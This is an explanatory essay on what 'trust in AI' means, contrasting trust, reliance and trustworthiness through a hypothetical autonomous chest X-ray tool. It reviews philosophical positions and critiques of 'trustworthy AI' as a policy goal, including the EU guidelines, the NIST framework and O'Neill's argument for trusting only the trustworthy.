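# Justified trust in AI: why "trust in AI" is a vague target and how evidence can replace it in high-stakes systems

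## What do trust, reliance and trustworthiness mean?

Justified trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is trust based on evidence that a system is reliable enough for how someone wants to use it. The topic draws on philosophy, psychology, computer science and safety engineering. It matters in practice because governments and companies have made trust a goal of AI policy. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, for example, treat trustworthiness as a prerequisite for societies to develop and use AI. Computer scientists try to build systems that people will trust enough to adopt, and psychologists write questionnaires to measure how much people trust them.

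These groups do not always mean the same thing by "trust". *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and notes that a person who says they trust an AI tool might mean that it performs well or that they could rely on it when unsure. They may also mean that it is sincere or good, roughly as a friend is, or only that they use it.

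Psychologists usually define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the starting point for much later philosophy of trust, gives as a first approximation "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Only some parties can have ill will, so a broader definition omits it and says that to trust is to accept vulnerability to another party's actions in the belief that it will do what one counts on it to do. Reliance requires only acting on the expectation that a person or thing will behave in a certain way, whatever one feels about it. A party is trustworthy if it is actually able and disposed to do what others count on it to do. Reliability is narrower and easier to measure, since it is how often a system performs a stated task correctly under stated conditions.

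### An X-ray that no radiologist reads

Suppose a hospital has more chest X-rays than its radiologists can report on time, so it installs an AI tool to sort them. When the tool classes an image as normal, it issues the report itself and no radiologist sees the image. Every other image goes to the radiologists' worklist as before. The tool can mistakenly send a healthy person's image to the worklist, which takes a radiologist a few minutes to review. It can also clear an image that shows a tumour, and then nobody looks at it until the patient comes back with symptoms.

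One such product is ChestLink, software for adult chest X-rays. According to Sectra's product page, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, it reports normal studies and signs them off without a radiologist. According to Sectra's *Oxipit*, a company profile, ChestLink came out in 2022 with Class IIb certification, the European Union's second-highest risk class for medical devices. Sectra completed its purchase of ChestLink's maker in April 2026.

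*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, an evidence review concerned mainly with screening, puts the reported share of chest X-rays that show disease at between 1% and 20%, so radiologists, who are in short supply, spend most of their reading time on healthy chests. This makes software that can report normal X-rays on its own attractive to hospitals, but *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, which focuses on the United Kingdom, identifies several obstacles. Somebody has to define "normal", show that the software works across different populations, and decide how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer cases of disease. British hospitals also lack a framework for deciding who is responsible for errors.

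The hypothetical X-ray tool is a high-stakes system because its errors can cause death, serious injury, loss of liberty or large-scale damage. This classification depends more on how the tool is used than on its technology. A classifier that sorts holiday photographs could share most of the X-ray tool's design and hurt nobody when it fails. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) names finance, healthcare and transport as fields where people make high-stakes decisions with AI. Parole is another, since a wrong recommendation can keep someone in prison.

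### Trust and reliance

Baier distinguishes trust from reliance using the story that Immanuel Kant's neighbours in Königsberg set their clocks by his daily walk. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but they could not have complained that he had let them down, let alone betrayed them, because they had relied on his habits and not on any good will towards them.

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) contrasts two cases. In the first, a burglar plans to break into a house on Monday and needs its owner to leave at 9 a.m., as she has every Monday for a month. In the second, a man in severe pain makes an appointment with the doctor who has managed his illness for fifteen years. Both men depend on what someone else will do, but it would be odd to say that the burglar trusts the homeowner.

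Baier also points out that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." Her example is a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go will keep buying there. They may count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off, and on the shopkeeper to keep employing the guards for the sake of profit, but they have lost the easy confidence they had before.

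Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus a further element, but they disagree about what that element is. For Baier, it is the other party's good will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* sets out Katherine Hawley's view that it is a commitment. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch and you eat the leftovers. You rely on the colleague's poor judgement of quantities, but you have no grievance if one day there are no leftovers. If the two of you have agreed to eat together and the colleague has told you what tomorrow's lunch will be, the colleague owes you an apology if there is nothing for you to eat.

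The usual way to tell trust from reliance is to ask which reaction fits when things go wrong. Betrayal is too strong a mark of broken trust, though many philosophers use it. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier's own wording has three grades: disappointed, let down and betrayed. A goalkeeper whose defender fails to cover the near post has reason to feel let down, but feeling betrayed would be excessive.

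In the hospital, a radiologist who has watched the tool for a year and found its errors rare relies on it much as the neighbours relied on Kant, by expecting a past pattern to continue. Suppose the hospital has also told its patients that it will check every X-ray properly. If the tool clears an image with a tumour on it, the patient can complain that the hospital broke its commitment, as well as that the prediction was wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust the tool itself, as opposed to the people behind it, but the patient has a grievance against the hospital either way.

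### Four meanings of one word

Confidence is an attitude. Researchers measure it by asking people questions such as "Do you trust ChatGPT?", but Everett and colleagues observe that many of their questionnaires also include questions about whether ChatGPT is reliable. Those questions are about what the software can do, and a respondent could consider it reliable but still feel uneasy about handing over a decision. One widely used scale has items on both the system's reliability and its integrity, so the total score combines a judgement of performance with a judgement of something like character.

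Acting on a system's output is a behaviour, and it does not always match the person's attitude of trust or distrust. Everett and colleagues describe research in which people professed trust in an AI system and then did not use it. In a study across several cultures, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet shifted their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* describes a climber who, with nothing else to hold on to, grabs a partner's hand while doubting that the partner will keep their grip. The climber's action is a form of trust, even though the climber distrusts the partner.

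The number of people who use a system is therefore weak evidence of how much confidence they have in it, particularly where they have little choice. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models the dealings between AI users and developers as a repeated game, criticises earlier models of AI governance for counting a user's decision to adopt a system as trust.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust between people, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. The same distinction applies to software. Everyone can doubt a trustworthy tool or be pleased with an untrustworthy one. Engineers can work on a tool's trustworthiness directly, but they have much less control over whether people trust it, since people form impressions from whatever cues they happen to get.

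Researchers disagree about what trustworthiness is a property of. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, identified seven conceptions of it, ranging from a feature of the individual system to something embedded in the institutions around it. There is a case for the wider view, because the same X-ray software is safer in a hospital where radiologists recheck a sample of the cleared images every week than in one where nobody does.

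Trust can also be a status. A system is "trusted" in this sense once an organisation gives it authority over a decision, whatever anyone feels about it. Computer security uses the word this way. A trusted component is one whose failure can break the security of the whole system, even if the engineers have little confidence in it. *Trust in medical artificial intelligence* (Nickel, 2022) describes how software gains this status in a clinic. A doctor used to decide whether a frail patient should have a certain treatment by using a few test results and personal observation, but now decides largely by a colour-coded risk score. The software has taken over part of the doctor's discretion, which is the authority to settle questions that no rule settles in advance.

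Nickel calls such a handover trust only if the doctor also expects the software to do the job and thinks it ought to. By this definition, a doctor who hands over the decision only because there is no other good option does not trust the software. This matters for the invented hospital, which may have bought its tool mainly because it could not hire enough radiologists.

When the hospital switches the tool on, the tool may be trusted in some of the four senses but not others. It has the status, because the hospital has authorised it to issue reports. The behaviour follows automatically, because nobody sees the images it clears. The radiologists may still have no confidence in it. Whether it deserves their confidence depends on its error rate on this hospital's patients, which perhaps nobody yet knows. A hospital can instead learn about the error rate before authorising the tool by running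 a silent trial, in which the software processes real patients' images while doctors work as if it were absent. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial at several sites.

### Who trusts whom, to do what

People usually trust each other only within limits. You might trust a neighbour to water your plants while you are away but not to look after your daughter. Philosophers capture this by describing trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. Baier's version, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, shows the limits of what A hands over. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has failed as a babysitter, however kind the motive. A minority of philosophers think trust with no task attached is more basic, citing an infant's trust in its mother, but hospitals do not buy software on the basis of that kind of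 trust.

How much people trust AI depends on who is trusting, which AI they are trusting, and what they are trusting it to do. In one review that Everett and colleagues cite, average trust in AI ranged from 47 points out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. They also cite a survey of 48,340 people in which almost half of the respondents were willing to trust AI in general, but people trusted it more for healthcare than for managing staff. They consider the question "Do people trust AI?" incomplete and would ask "Trust which AI to do what?" instead.

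The task needs to be stated more precisely than it usually is. The invented tool's task is to pick out adult chest X-rays with no abnormality, which is more precise than "reading X-rays" but still leaves open whether an old, healed rib fracture counts as an abnormality. If the hospital starts to feed children's X-rays through the tool, it is counting on the tool for a different task, and any grounds it had for confidence may not carry over.

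The phrase "trust in AI" is least clear about who or what is being trusted. It may be the model, the company that developed it, the organisation that uses it or the body that oversees them all. Trusting one of these does not mean trusting the others. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI that draws on the World Values Survey, distinguishes trust in a system's competence from trust in technology companies and trust in government regulators. It also cites evidence that distrust of humans can sometimes raise trust in AI. A patient might think well of the software but badly of the firm that sells it, or have no opinion of either and trust the hospital.

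The parties to the X-ray tool therefore trust different things and stand to lose different things.

| Who | Counts on whom | To do what | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | The hospital, and through it a tool the patient may never have heard of | Notice disease if the X-ray shows it | A late or missed diagnosis, possibly death |
| Radiologist | The tool, and the managers who chose it | Keep only normal images off the worklist | Blame for reports that no radiologist wrote, and a working day made up of the harder cases |
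| Hospital | The developer and the regulator | Supply and approve software that works on this hospital's patients | Harm to patients, legal claims, the cost of rereading thousands of cleared images |
| Regulator | The developer and the hospitals | Provide honest test results and report errors promptly | The same fault in every hospital that bought the product, and damage to its own standing |

If software missed a tumour, people would blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital rather than the software, as Hatherley remarks of AI misdiagnosis generally. The radiologist is in the most awkward position, because they may have to explain the report to a family or a court even if they never saw the image.

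The patient has the most to lose and the least control. A hospital can switch the tool off, a regulator can withdraw its approval, and a radiologist can ask to see the cleared images. The patient usually cannot inspect the tool or its record and must leave the checking to others.

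## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

A patient of the invented hospital depends on the X-ray software, on the firm that made it and on the managers who bought it. Few people doubt that the patient can trust the firm and the managers, but several philosophers and computer scientists deny that anyone can trust the software. They call trust in AI a category mistake, meaning that it applies a concept to the wrong kind of thing. If they are right, calling the software untrustworthy is as confused as calling it trustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) reject this argument in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, where they compare the alleged mistake to giving colours to numbers.

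### The category argument

*No One Should Trust AI* (Bryson, 2018) defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what it will do. It argues that AI is a set of techniques for building software, so its only peers are other software techniques, which do not trust anything. The premise that trust requires peers is doubtful, since a child can trust a parent, and patients trust doctors partly because doctors know more than they do. The argument is also about a set of techniques, whereas a hospital buys one particular product, which is easier to form a view about.

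Bryson also claims that nobody should need to trust AI, because developers can find out how likely a system is to perform its task, and the law can hold the people behind it to account. Bryson rejects the objection that machine learning makes software too complex for this, arguing that societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, although their employees' brains are far harder to inspect than any software. Records of who did what and why make this possible. Software developers can keep such records of the code they wrote, the data and software libraries they used, and the tests they ran before release. Bryson would make them liable for damage unless they could prove that they had taken this care.

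*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion by examining three philosophical accounts of trust. All three hold that if A trusts B to do something, A is confident that B will do it, believes that B is competent, and is vulnerable if B fails. Ryan grants that people can have this relationship with AI. The accounts differ on what B's motives must be and whether A could feel betrayed.

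The rational account treats trust as a prediction, so the trusted party's motives do not matter and AI can be trusted. Ryan thinks this is only reliance. If a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions, they can predict his behaviour and plan around it, but they do not trust him. Ryan also borrows the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that competent people with the same evidence should come to agree about how reliable someone is, but need not agree about whether to trust that person. People who sign a peace treaty or grant an amnesty sometimes trust a party despite its poor record.

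On the affective account of trust, A expects B to act out of goodwill and to be moved by the thought that A is counting on B. Ryan argues that AI cannot meet this expectation because nothing matters to it. Developers can program a system to display concern, but it has no feelings about the person it is dealing with.

The normative account requires that B can fairly be blamed. Ryan discusses the philosopher Herman Tavani's imaginary robot chauffeur, which will not drive through a red light when Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down but accepts that accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair, since it could only follow its program. Ryan classes this reaction as disappointment, which Kant's neighbours would also have felt if he had overslept. Ryan would therefore replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and keep "trust" for people and organisations.

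Hatherley applies the argument to medicine. When a doctor uses a stethoscope, the patient trusts the doctor's interpretation of the sounds. If AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will have to defer to it, and patients will then depend on the judgement of something that has no goodwill or obligations towards them. Hatherley worries that this will make the relationship between doctor and patient shallower. The harm would be practical as well as emotional, because patients who trust their doctor are more willing to reveal sensitive information and keep to their treatment. It would probably be greater in family medicine than in radiology, where many patients never meet the radiologist.

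### Obligations without feelings

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, argue that it makes sense to ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and that the answer does not seem to depend on whether the car has goodwill. If a theory of trustworthiness implies otherwise, they think it is too closely modelled on humans. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. Trustworthiness comes in degrees, and context determines which obligations matter and how strong the disposition has to be.

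On this view, a machine can have obligations because it has functions. Hearts exist partly because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive, so a heart should pump blood. A heart that beats at the wrong rate is malfunctioning, even though it has no motives. Software can acquire a function from its designers or from a similar history of success.

Simion and Kelp argue that the designers' plan only partly determines what a system should do. They imagine a cancer-diagnosis system with a design flaw that makes it miss the most ordinary tumours. The system does exactly what its plan specifies, but it should still recognise those tumours, because that is what a cancer-diagnosis system is for.

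In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) reply to critics who object that machines cannot betray anyone. They return to Hawley's example of leftover lunch, which you can predict you will get but are not owed. If trust differs from reliance because it involves an expectation about what someone or something *ought* to do, then people can trust software, since software ought to perform its function. Kelp and Simion also doubt that trust requires a risk of betrayal, since believers who think God could never betray them still trust God.

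A reliability figure presupposes a stated task, and the functional account helps to decide what that task should be. Suppose the maker of the X-ray tool excludes small nodules from its specification, and the tool performs perfectly on everything else. It is reliable at its stated task but dangerous for clearing chest X-rays. Simion and Kelp can explain why it is untrustworthy, but a critic who prefers to speak of reliability can reach the same verdict by insisting on a better statement of the task.

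Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, doubts that the account works beyond diagnostic systems. The function of YouTube's recommender system, for example, is to keep people watching. The system could do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, but it would be odd to call it trustworthy. Kelp and Simion answer that it would be trustworthy for keeping people watching, which they consider the right result. Their answer is consistent, but it means a system can be trustworthy at something its users would never have asked for.

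The account also leaves open who is to blame for a failure. A malfunctioning heart departs from a norm, but nobody resents it or demands an explanation from it. If the X-ray tool misses a tumour, the theory implies that it has failed to do what it should, but the patient still needs to find out whom to complain to.

### Choosing a wider concept

Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, treats the dispute as partly a matter of choice and asks which concept of trust would be best for people to have. A good concept should separate trust from reliance, explain how trust can be rational, account for people's feelings when it fails, and make sense of distrust. Theories that restrict trust to agents can do all this, and Viehoff thinks a rival theory can too. On the rival theory, trusting something means relying on it without stopping to question whether it will do what is needed. A climber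 can trust a rope in this sense, and a violinist whose bow fails mid-concert may feel something stronger than disappointment but weaker than betrayal.

Viehoff finds that neither concept is clearly better as long as everyone knows which one they are using, but in practice people may mix the two. Ryan worries that people who speak of trusting AI will be deceived about what it can do and will lose sight of the companies' responsibility. Viehoff cites research in which people who thought that AI could be trustworthy were no more likely than others to assign it full moral responsibility.

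Viehoff's more original argument is that if only agents can be trusted, then only agents can be distrusted, and a company can tell people who distrust its product that they have misunderstood the word. Viehoff thinks people need a way to express distrust, including anger, when large companies more or less force them to use technology that is hard to understand. A critic could reply that people should direct that anger at the company. Viehoff's argument depends on how the public would use the wider concept of trust, which Viehoff admits is hard to predict.

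Zanotti and colleagues treat trust in people and trust in AI as two concepts rather than one wide one. They accept that AI lacks human motives, but they deny that this makes trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called the idea behind the European guidelines. Suppose a colleague holds a rickety ladder while you climb it. You count on the colleague's ability to hold it and on their moral obligation not to let you fall on purpose. For AI, Zanotti and colleagues think that fairness, transparency, human oversight and respect for people's autonomy can take the place of that obligation. The two kinds of trust would then share a core, because both involve a vulnerable person who needs some assurance beyond a good record.

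Some of the examples support this better than others. Some systems for detecting skin cancer perform significantly worse on dark skin, but that is a failure of reliability for those patients, and a hospital could discover it by measuring accuracy separately for each group. Opacity is a better example, because if nobody can reconstruct how a system arrived at a wrong diagnosis, its accuracy rate does not settle who is responsible. Even so, the developer and the hospital are the ones obliged to keep the software fair and arrange its oversight, whereas the colleague on the ground has the obligation personally.

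*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) offers a more convincing example of what reliability leaves out. A health insurer uses a system to estimate people's risk of illness and raises their premiums accordingly. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets every requirement. Even if its scores are not too high, a customer may still have good reason to distrust it, because the insurer would make more money if they were. The example supports both sides, since a person can reasonably want more than a reliable system, but the reason for distrust lies mainly with the insurer.

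### Systems that make promises

Bryson, Ryan and Hatherley published their arguments between 2018 and 2020, and Ryan's covers only narrow AI, which is built for specific tasks. Chatbots raise a harder problem because they produce sentences that look like promises. Suppose the hospital adds a chat assistant, and a patient reads in its reply that it will alert a doctor if the X-ray shows anything unusual. The patient's expectation now goes beyond a prediction based on past behaviour and resembles the kind that a promise creates. For philosophers such as Hawley, a commitment turns reliance into trust.

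*Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) examines the related question of whether AI can be honest. It defines an honest act as one that gives the other party good reason to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. This takes more than avoiding falsehoods. When pursuers met Saint Athanasius rowing on a river and asked him where the traitor Athanasius was, his reply, "Not far away", was true but dishonest.

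Honesty in this sense depends on trust, and to trust someone is to treat them as a person, so Nejati-Mehr and colleagues conclude that a system can be honest or dishonest only if it is appropriate to treat it as a person. They do not decide whether any AI system could qualify, but they ask developers to be consistent. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude describes Claude much as if it were a person, so Anthropic can coherently ask Claude to be honest, whether or not it is right to treat Claude that way. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would be safe partly because it has no agency. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that its safety cannot also depend on honesty, and that Bengio's group should describe it as reliable, as one would a calculator.

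They also point out that what honesty requires depends on a speaker's role. A lawyer in court may keep quiet about facts that would harm a client, though the same silence might be dishonest outside that role. People use chatbots as friends, doctors, legal advisers and therapists, and may switch between these roles within one conversation. A patient who asks the hospital's assistant whether their chest is clear may not know whether they are getting a friend's reassurance or a radiologist's report, which would need more evidence.

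The category argument is therefore weaker for such systems than it first appears. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (Song, 2023) defends a theory based on goodwill but allows that future AI might have goodwill and so be trustworthy. By contrast, calling a number red is a category mistake because no future discovery could give a number a colour. If a future machine could qualify for trust, the critics are claiming only that present machines lack certain features, and they would need to check this again as the machines change.

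Their claim about blame has held up better. If the assistant fails to alert a doctor, it cannot pay compensation or lose a medical licence. Its message is more like an automated letter from the hospital, which commits the hospital even if no employee wrote it.

### Who has to answer

Some philosophers think that nobody is responsible for the harm done by systems that learn. Andreas Matthias argues that it would be unjust to blame the developers, because nobody has enough control over such a machine. Ryan replies that companies are already held responsible for products that don't behave as designed, and would welcome liability making AI companies more cautious. Bryson adds that legal penalties work on people because people suffer when they lose money, liberty or status, and that AI systems with legal personhood would be "the ultimate shell company".

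Those who defend trust in AI need not disagree. On Nickel's account, which Viehoff finds attractive, a doctor can trust the software to do its job, but the blame for a failure falls on the designer. Song proposes that trustworthy AI consists of reliable technology and trustworthy people and institutions around it. Kelp and Simion object that an institution can treat a group unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every tool works. A hospital therefore has good reason to examine its overall results as well as its staff's conduct.

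The patient has a claim to an answer whichever theory is correct. Paaßen and colleagues use the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk, which people take by making a decision, and danger, which comes to them from outside. The managers who install the X-ray tool take a risk, while the patient faces a danger. Luhmann connects trust only with risk, so on his view it makes little sense to ask the patient to trust the tool. The patient can ask the hospital why it allowed software to clear X-rays that nobody read, what it knew about the error rate, and what it will change. An accuracy figure is at most part of the answer to the second question, and only the people who made the decisions can answer the others.

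Both sides can support the same policies for the hospital, for somewhat different reasons.

| Policy | Why critics of "trust in AI" can accept it | Why its defenders can accept it |
|---|---|---|
| State the tool's task and test the tool against it | People should know how likely it is to do the task | The task sets out what the tool ought to do |
| Keep records of development, testing and use | Records show which people were at fault | Fairness and oversight need checking after release |
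| Make the developer or the hospital liable, never the software | Software is not a fit subject of blame | A person can trust software and still blame its designer |
| Tell patients about the tool and name someone who will answer complaints | Patients can then decide whether to trust the people responsible | Patients cannot distrust a tool they have never heard of |

Philosophers still disagree about what to call a tool that passes its tests. Ryan would call it reliable, while Simion and Kelp would call it trustworthy if it does what a tool of its kind should do. Some computer scientists tie trust to a contract, an explicit statement of what people are trusting the system to do. They can then use the word "trust" without deciding whether software has motives.

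## Why is "more trust in AI" a poor goal for policy?

Policies that aim to increase trust in AI rarely include a contract of this kind. *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* (Reinhardt, 2022) examined about 100 AI ethics guidelines from governments, companies and research institutes. Most that discuss trust treat it as something to build or increase, and only a few warn against too much of it. The guidelines differ on whose trust they mean. Companies usually write about their customers, other organisations about the general public, and some healthcare guidelines about doctors. They also differ on whether people should trust the AI system or its developers.

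Critics object to the goal for two reasons. First, it is vague, and a government cannot sensibly increase something it has not defined. Second, people trust a friend or a family doctor because they know them, but a piece of software has too many strangers behind it for anyone to know them all.

### A list of good qualities

The best-known attempt to define trustworthy AI is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a group of 52 experts who advised the Commission. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements for it. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It is part of a framework that NIST is now revising. The two lists overlap, and most of their items could apply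 to the invented hospital's X-ray tool.

| European requirement | Nearest NIST characteristic | What it might mean for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None | A radiologist can inspect and overrule the tool's reports |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | It misses very little disease, and nobody can tamper with it |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Patients' images stay confidential |
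| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Patients know that software reported their X-ray, and radiologists can find out why it called an image normal |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | It works as well for women as for men |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | It uses little energy |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Somebody investigates a missed tumour and compensates the patient |

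A hospital may be unable to satisfy every row of the table, even though hardly anyone would object to any one of them. If a radiologist has to check every image that the tool clears, the tool saves no time. To find out whether the tool misses more disease in some ethnic groups, the hospital has to record its patients' ethnicity, which some patients would rather keep private.

NIST acknowledges such conflicts. Developers may have to give up some accuracy to make a system easier to interpret, and privacy protections can also reduce accuracy when data are scarce. Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues add in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* that making a system fairer between groups may make it less fair between individuals. Suppose the X-ray tool misses more disease in women than in men. The hospital could set it to flag possible disease more readily in women's images, but the tool would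 then treat a man and a woman with almost identical X-rays differently.

NIST leaves these choices to the organisations involved and asks them to decide openly and give good reasons. This is defensible, since a balance that suits an X-ray tool would be wrong for a film recommender. NIST also sets one priority by making validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness. But it describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is hard to reconcile with its advice to trade some characteristics off against others. A hospital that chose a less interpretable tool because it missed fewer tumours could not learn from NIST's framework whether it had chosen the more trustworthy one.

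Reinhardt found no single principle that every guideline connected with trust, and warns that trustworthiness could become "an umbrella term for all things in general considered 'good'". On this view, people expect AI systems to be just, unbiased and respectful of human rights, although their own societies often fail at all of these. A developer can then meet the easy requirements, neglect the difficult ones and still call the product trustworthy, and the buyer cannot tell which requirements it took seriously.

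Reinhardt suggests that guideline writers could shorten the list of principles, rank them strictly or drop the word "trustworthy", but does not choose between these options. A strict ranking would be hard to follow in practice. If avoiding missed disease always came first, a hospital would have to pay for a second and third radiologist to read every image as long as this caught one more tumour. Fixed limits seem more workable. The hospital could set a maximum acceptable rate of missed disease, then compare the tools that meet this limit on speed, privacy and cost.

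Tropmann-Frick and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act mentions trustworthiness in only two articles, one on the Act's purpose and one on voluntary codes of conduct. Companies' legal duties therefore have to come from more specific provisions.

### The charge of marketing

Metzinger, who called trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense, was a member of the group that wrote the European guidelines. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, separates this philosophical objection from Metzinger's political one, that trustworthy AI was "a marketing narrative invented by industry". Someone who thinks machines can be trustworthy could still accept the political objection.

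Some evidence supports this. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that 26 of the group's 52 members came from companies or their lobbying associations, and only four were experts in ethics. Metzinger and a colleague from the online retailer Zalando were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members pressed the group to drop the term, and it does not appear in the final version, which describes tensions between principles that people should weigh against each other. Metzinger (2019) objected in slides from March that sometimes no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, a case that a list of aims to balance cannot cover.

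Metzinger accuses companies of "ethics washing", or prolonging an ethical debate to delay or prevent legislation. The guidelines did delay the group's work on legislation, because in November 2018 it interrupted its discussion of laws for fear of finishing the guidelines late. But the European Union passed the AI Act in 2024, so if companies hoped to prevent a law, they failed.

Metzinger thought the guidelines were the best document on the subject in the world, but he also called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in an opinion article, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* reproduces in part. He told Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine about universities, that Europe's basic idea of competing on trustworthiness was exactly right. If people could not trust American and Chinese technology on ethical grounds, Europe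 could offer technology that they could trust. He seems to have objected to making that offer without binding rules to back it up.

The companies' interest in the goal is a reason to ask how anyone would know whether a policy had achieved it, though that interest does not prove the goal is bad.

### What a survey of trust measures

Everett and colleagues cite a large survey in which almost half of the respondents were willing to trust AI in general. That figure does not show what evidence the respondents had, or whether the systems they had in mind deserved their trust.

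In her BBC lecture *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) objected to such general questions in opinion polls. She argued that people who answer them average out judgements they normally keep apart. She might trust her doctor to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says "To do what?" is a sensible reply to a pollster who asks whether you trust fishmongers.

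A government that makes trust in AI its goal would count any rise in trust as success, whatever the cause. If the share of people willing to trust AI rises to 60% next year, AI systems may have become safer. But the rise could also come from an advertising campaign or from people getting used to chatbots, neither of which makes anyone safer.

More specific questions help a little, since people trust AI more for some tasks than for others. But even if asked "Would you let software clear your chest X-ray?", most people would answer without ever having seen such a tool's error rate.

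What people do is sometimes better evidence of trust than what they say. O'Neill observes that people who tell pollsters they distrust hospital consultants still want operations, and are cross when the hospital delays them. People who really distrust tap water can boil it or buy bottled water. But O'Neill thinks behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust when people have no alternative, as with the hospital patients.

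Some researchers measure trust in AI by how much people use it. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, criticise studies that equate trust with how often programmers accept code suggested by an AI tool. Some of these studies have co-authors at Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A programmer who is short of time may accept code without trusting it, and many programmers use AI tools whose accuracy they distrust. Companies that sell the tools have an interest in counting every accepted suggestion as a sign of trust. Baltes and colleagues warn that without a tested model of trust, trust becomes "an empty marketing concept".

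### Trust in the trustworthy

O'Neill calls more trust "a stupid aim". The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had plenty of trust, and would have been better off with less. She would rather people trusted the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy.

Trust can rise without judgement improving, as a made-up example shows. Suppose salespeople offer an X-ray tool to 100 hospitals, and the tool is safe at 50 of them and unsafe at the other 50. The hospitals cannot tell which is which, and half of each group buy it. They have made 50 good decisions, because 25 hospitals bought a safe tool and 25 refused an unsafe one. A government campaign then persuades 80% of each group to buy. Now 40 hospitals have bought a safe tool but only 10 have refused an unsafe one, so the number of good decisions is still 50. Trust has risen by 30 percentage points, but the hospitals' judgement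 is no better, and 15 more of them are using a tool that could kill someone.

O'Neill judges whether people are trustworthy in a particular matter by looking for evidence that they are competent, honest and reliable. A person can have some of these qualities and lack others. Some of her friends are competent and honest but too forgetful for her to trust them to post a letter. Others are sure they can do things that they cannot.

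O'Neill was talking about people and institutions, but a hospital can also use her tests on the X-ray tool if it judges the software on competence and reliability, and the company that sells it on honesty. The software is competent if it can tell a healthy chest from a diseased one, and reliable in her sense if it does so consistently. If the company hides its failed trials, the hospital cannot rely on its claims about the software's competence.

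O'Neill also thinks it is a mistake to talk about rebuilding trust, because trust is something other people give. All a company can do is be trustworthy and give people usable evidence that it is. Her example is the shop that sells her socks and gives refunds without asking questions. By making itself vulnerable to its customers, the shop shows that it believes what it says about its socks.

The maker of the X-ray tool could similarly agree to pay compensation for every tumour the tool misses. That promise would be better evidence than a brochure, but weaker than the sock shop's refund. A customer soon notices a hole in a sock, but a patient may not discover a missed tumour for a year, and money does not undo a late diagnosis. A large company might also decide that paying claims is cheaper than improving the software.

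O'Neill's aim is clearer than "more trust", but it is hard for people to follow. She could judge her friends and her sock shop from many years of experience, whereas a patient with a cough has one X-ray and no way to test the software that interprets it.

### Trust between strangers

The security technologist Bruce Schneier starts from this difficulty. Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*, distinguishes interpersonal trust, which is trust in someone as a person, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably. The argument runs roughly as follows:

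1. Interpersonal trust rests on people's morals and their concern for their reputation, which others learn about through personal contact.
2. In a large society, everyone depends on many people with whom they have no such contact.
3. Laws and security technologies can make strangers behave reliably without it.
4. Large societies therefore have to replace much of their interpersonal trust with social trust, which laws and technologies create.

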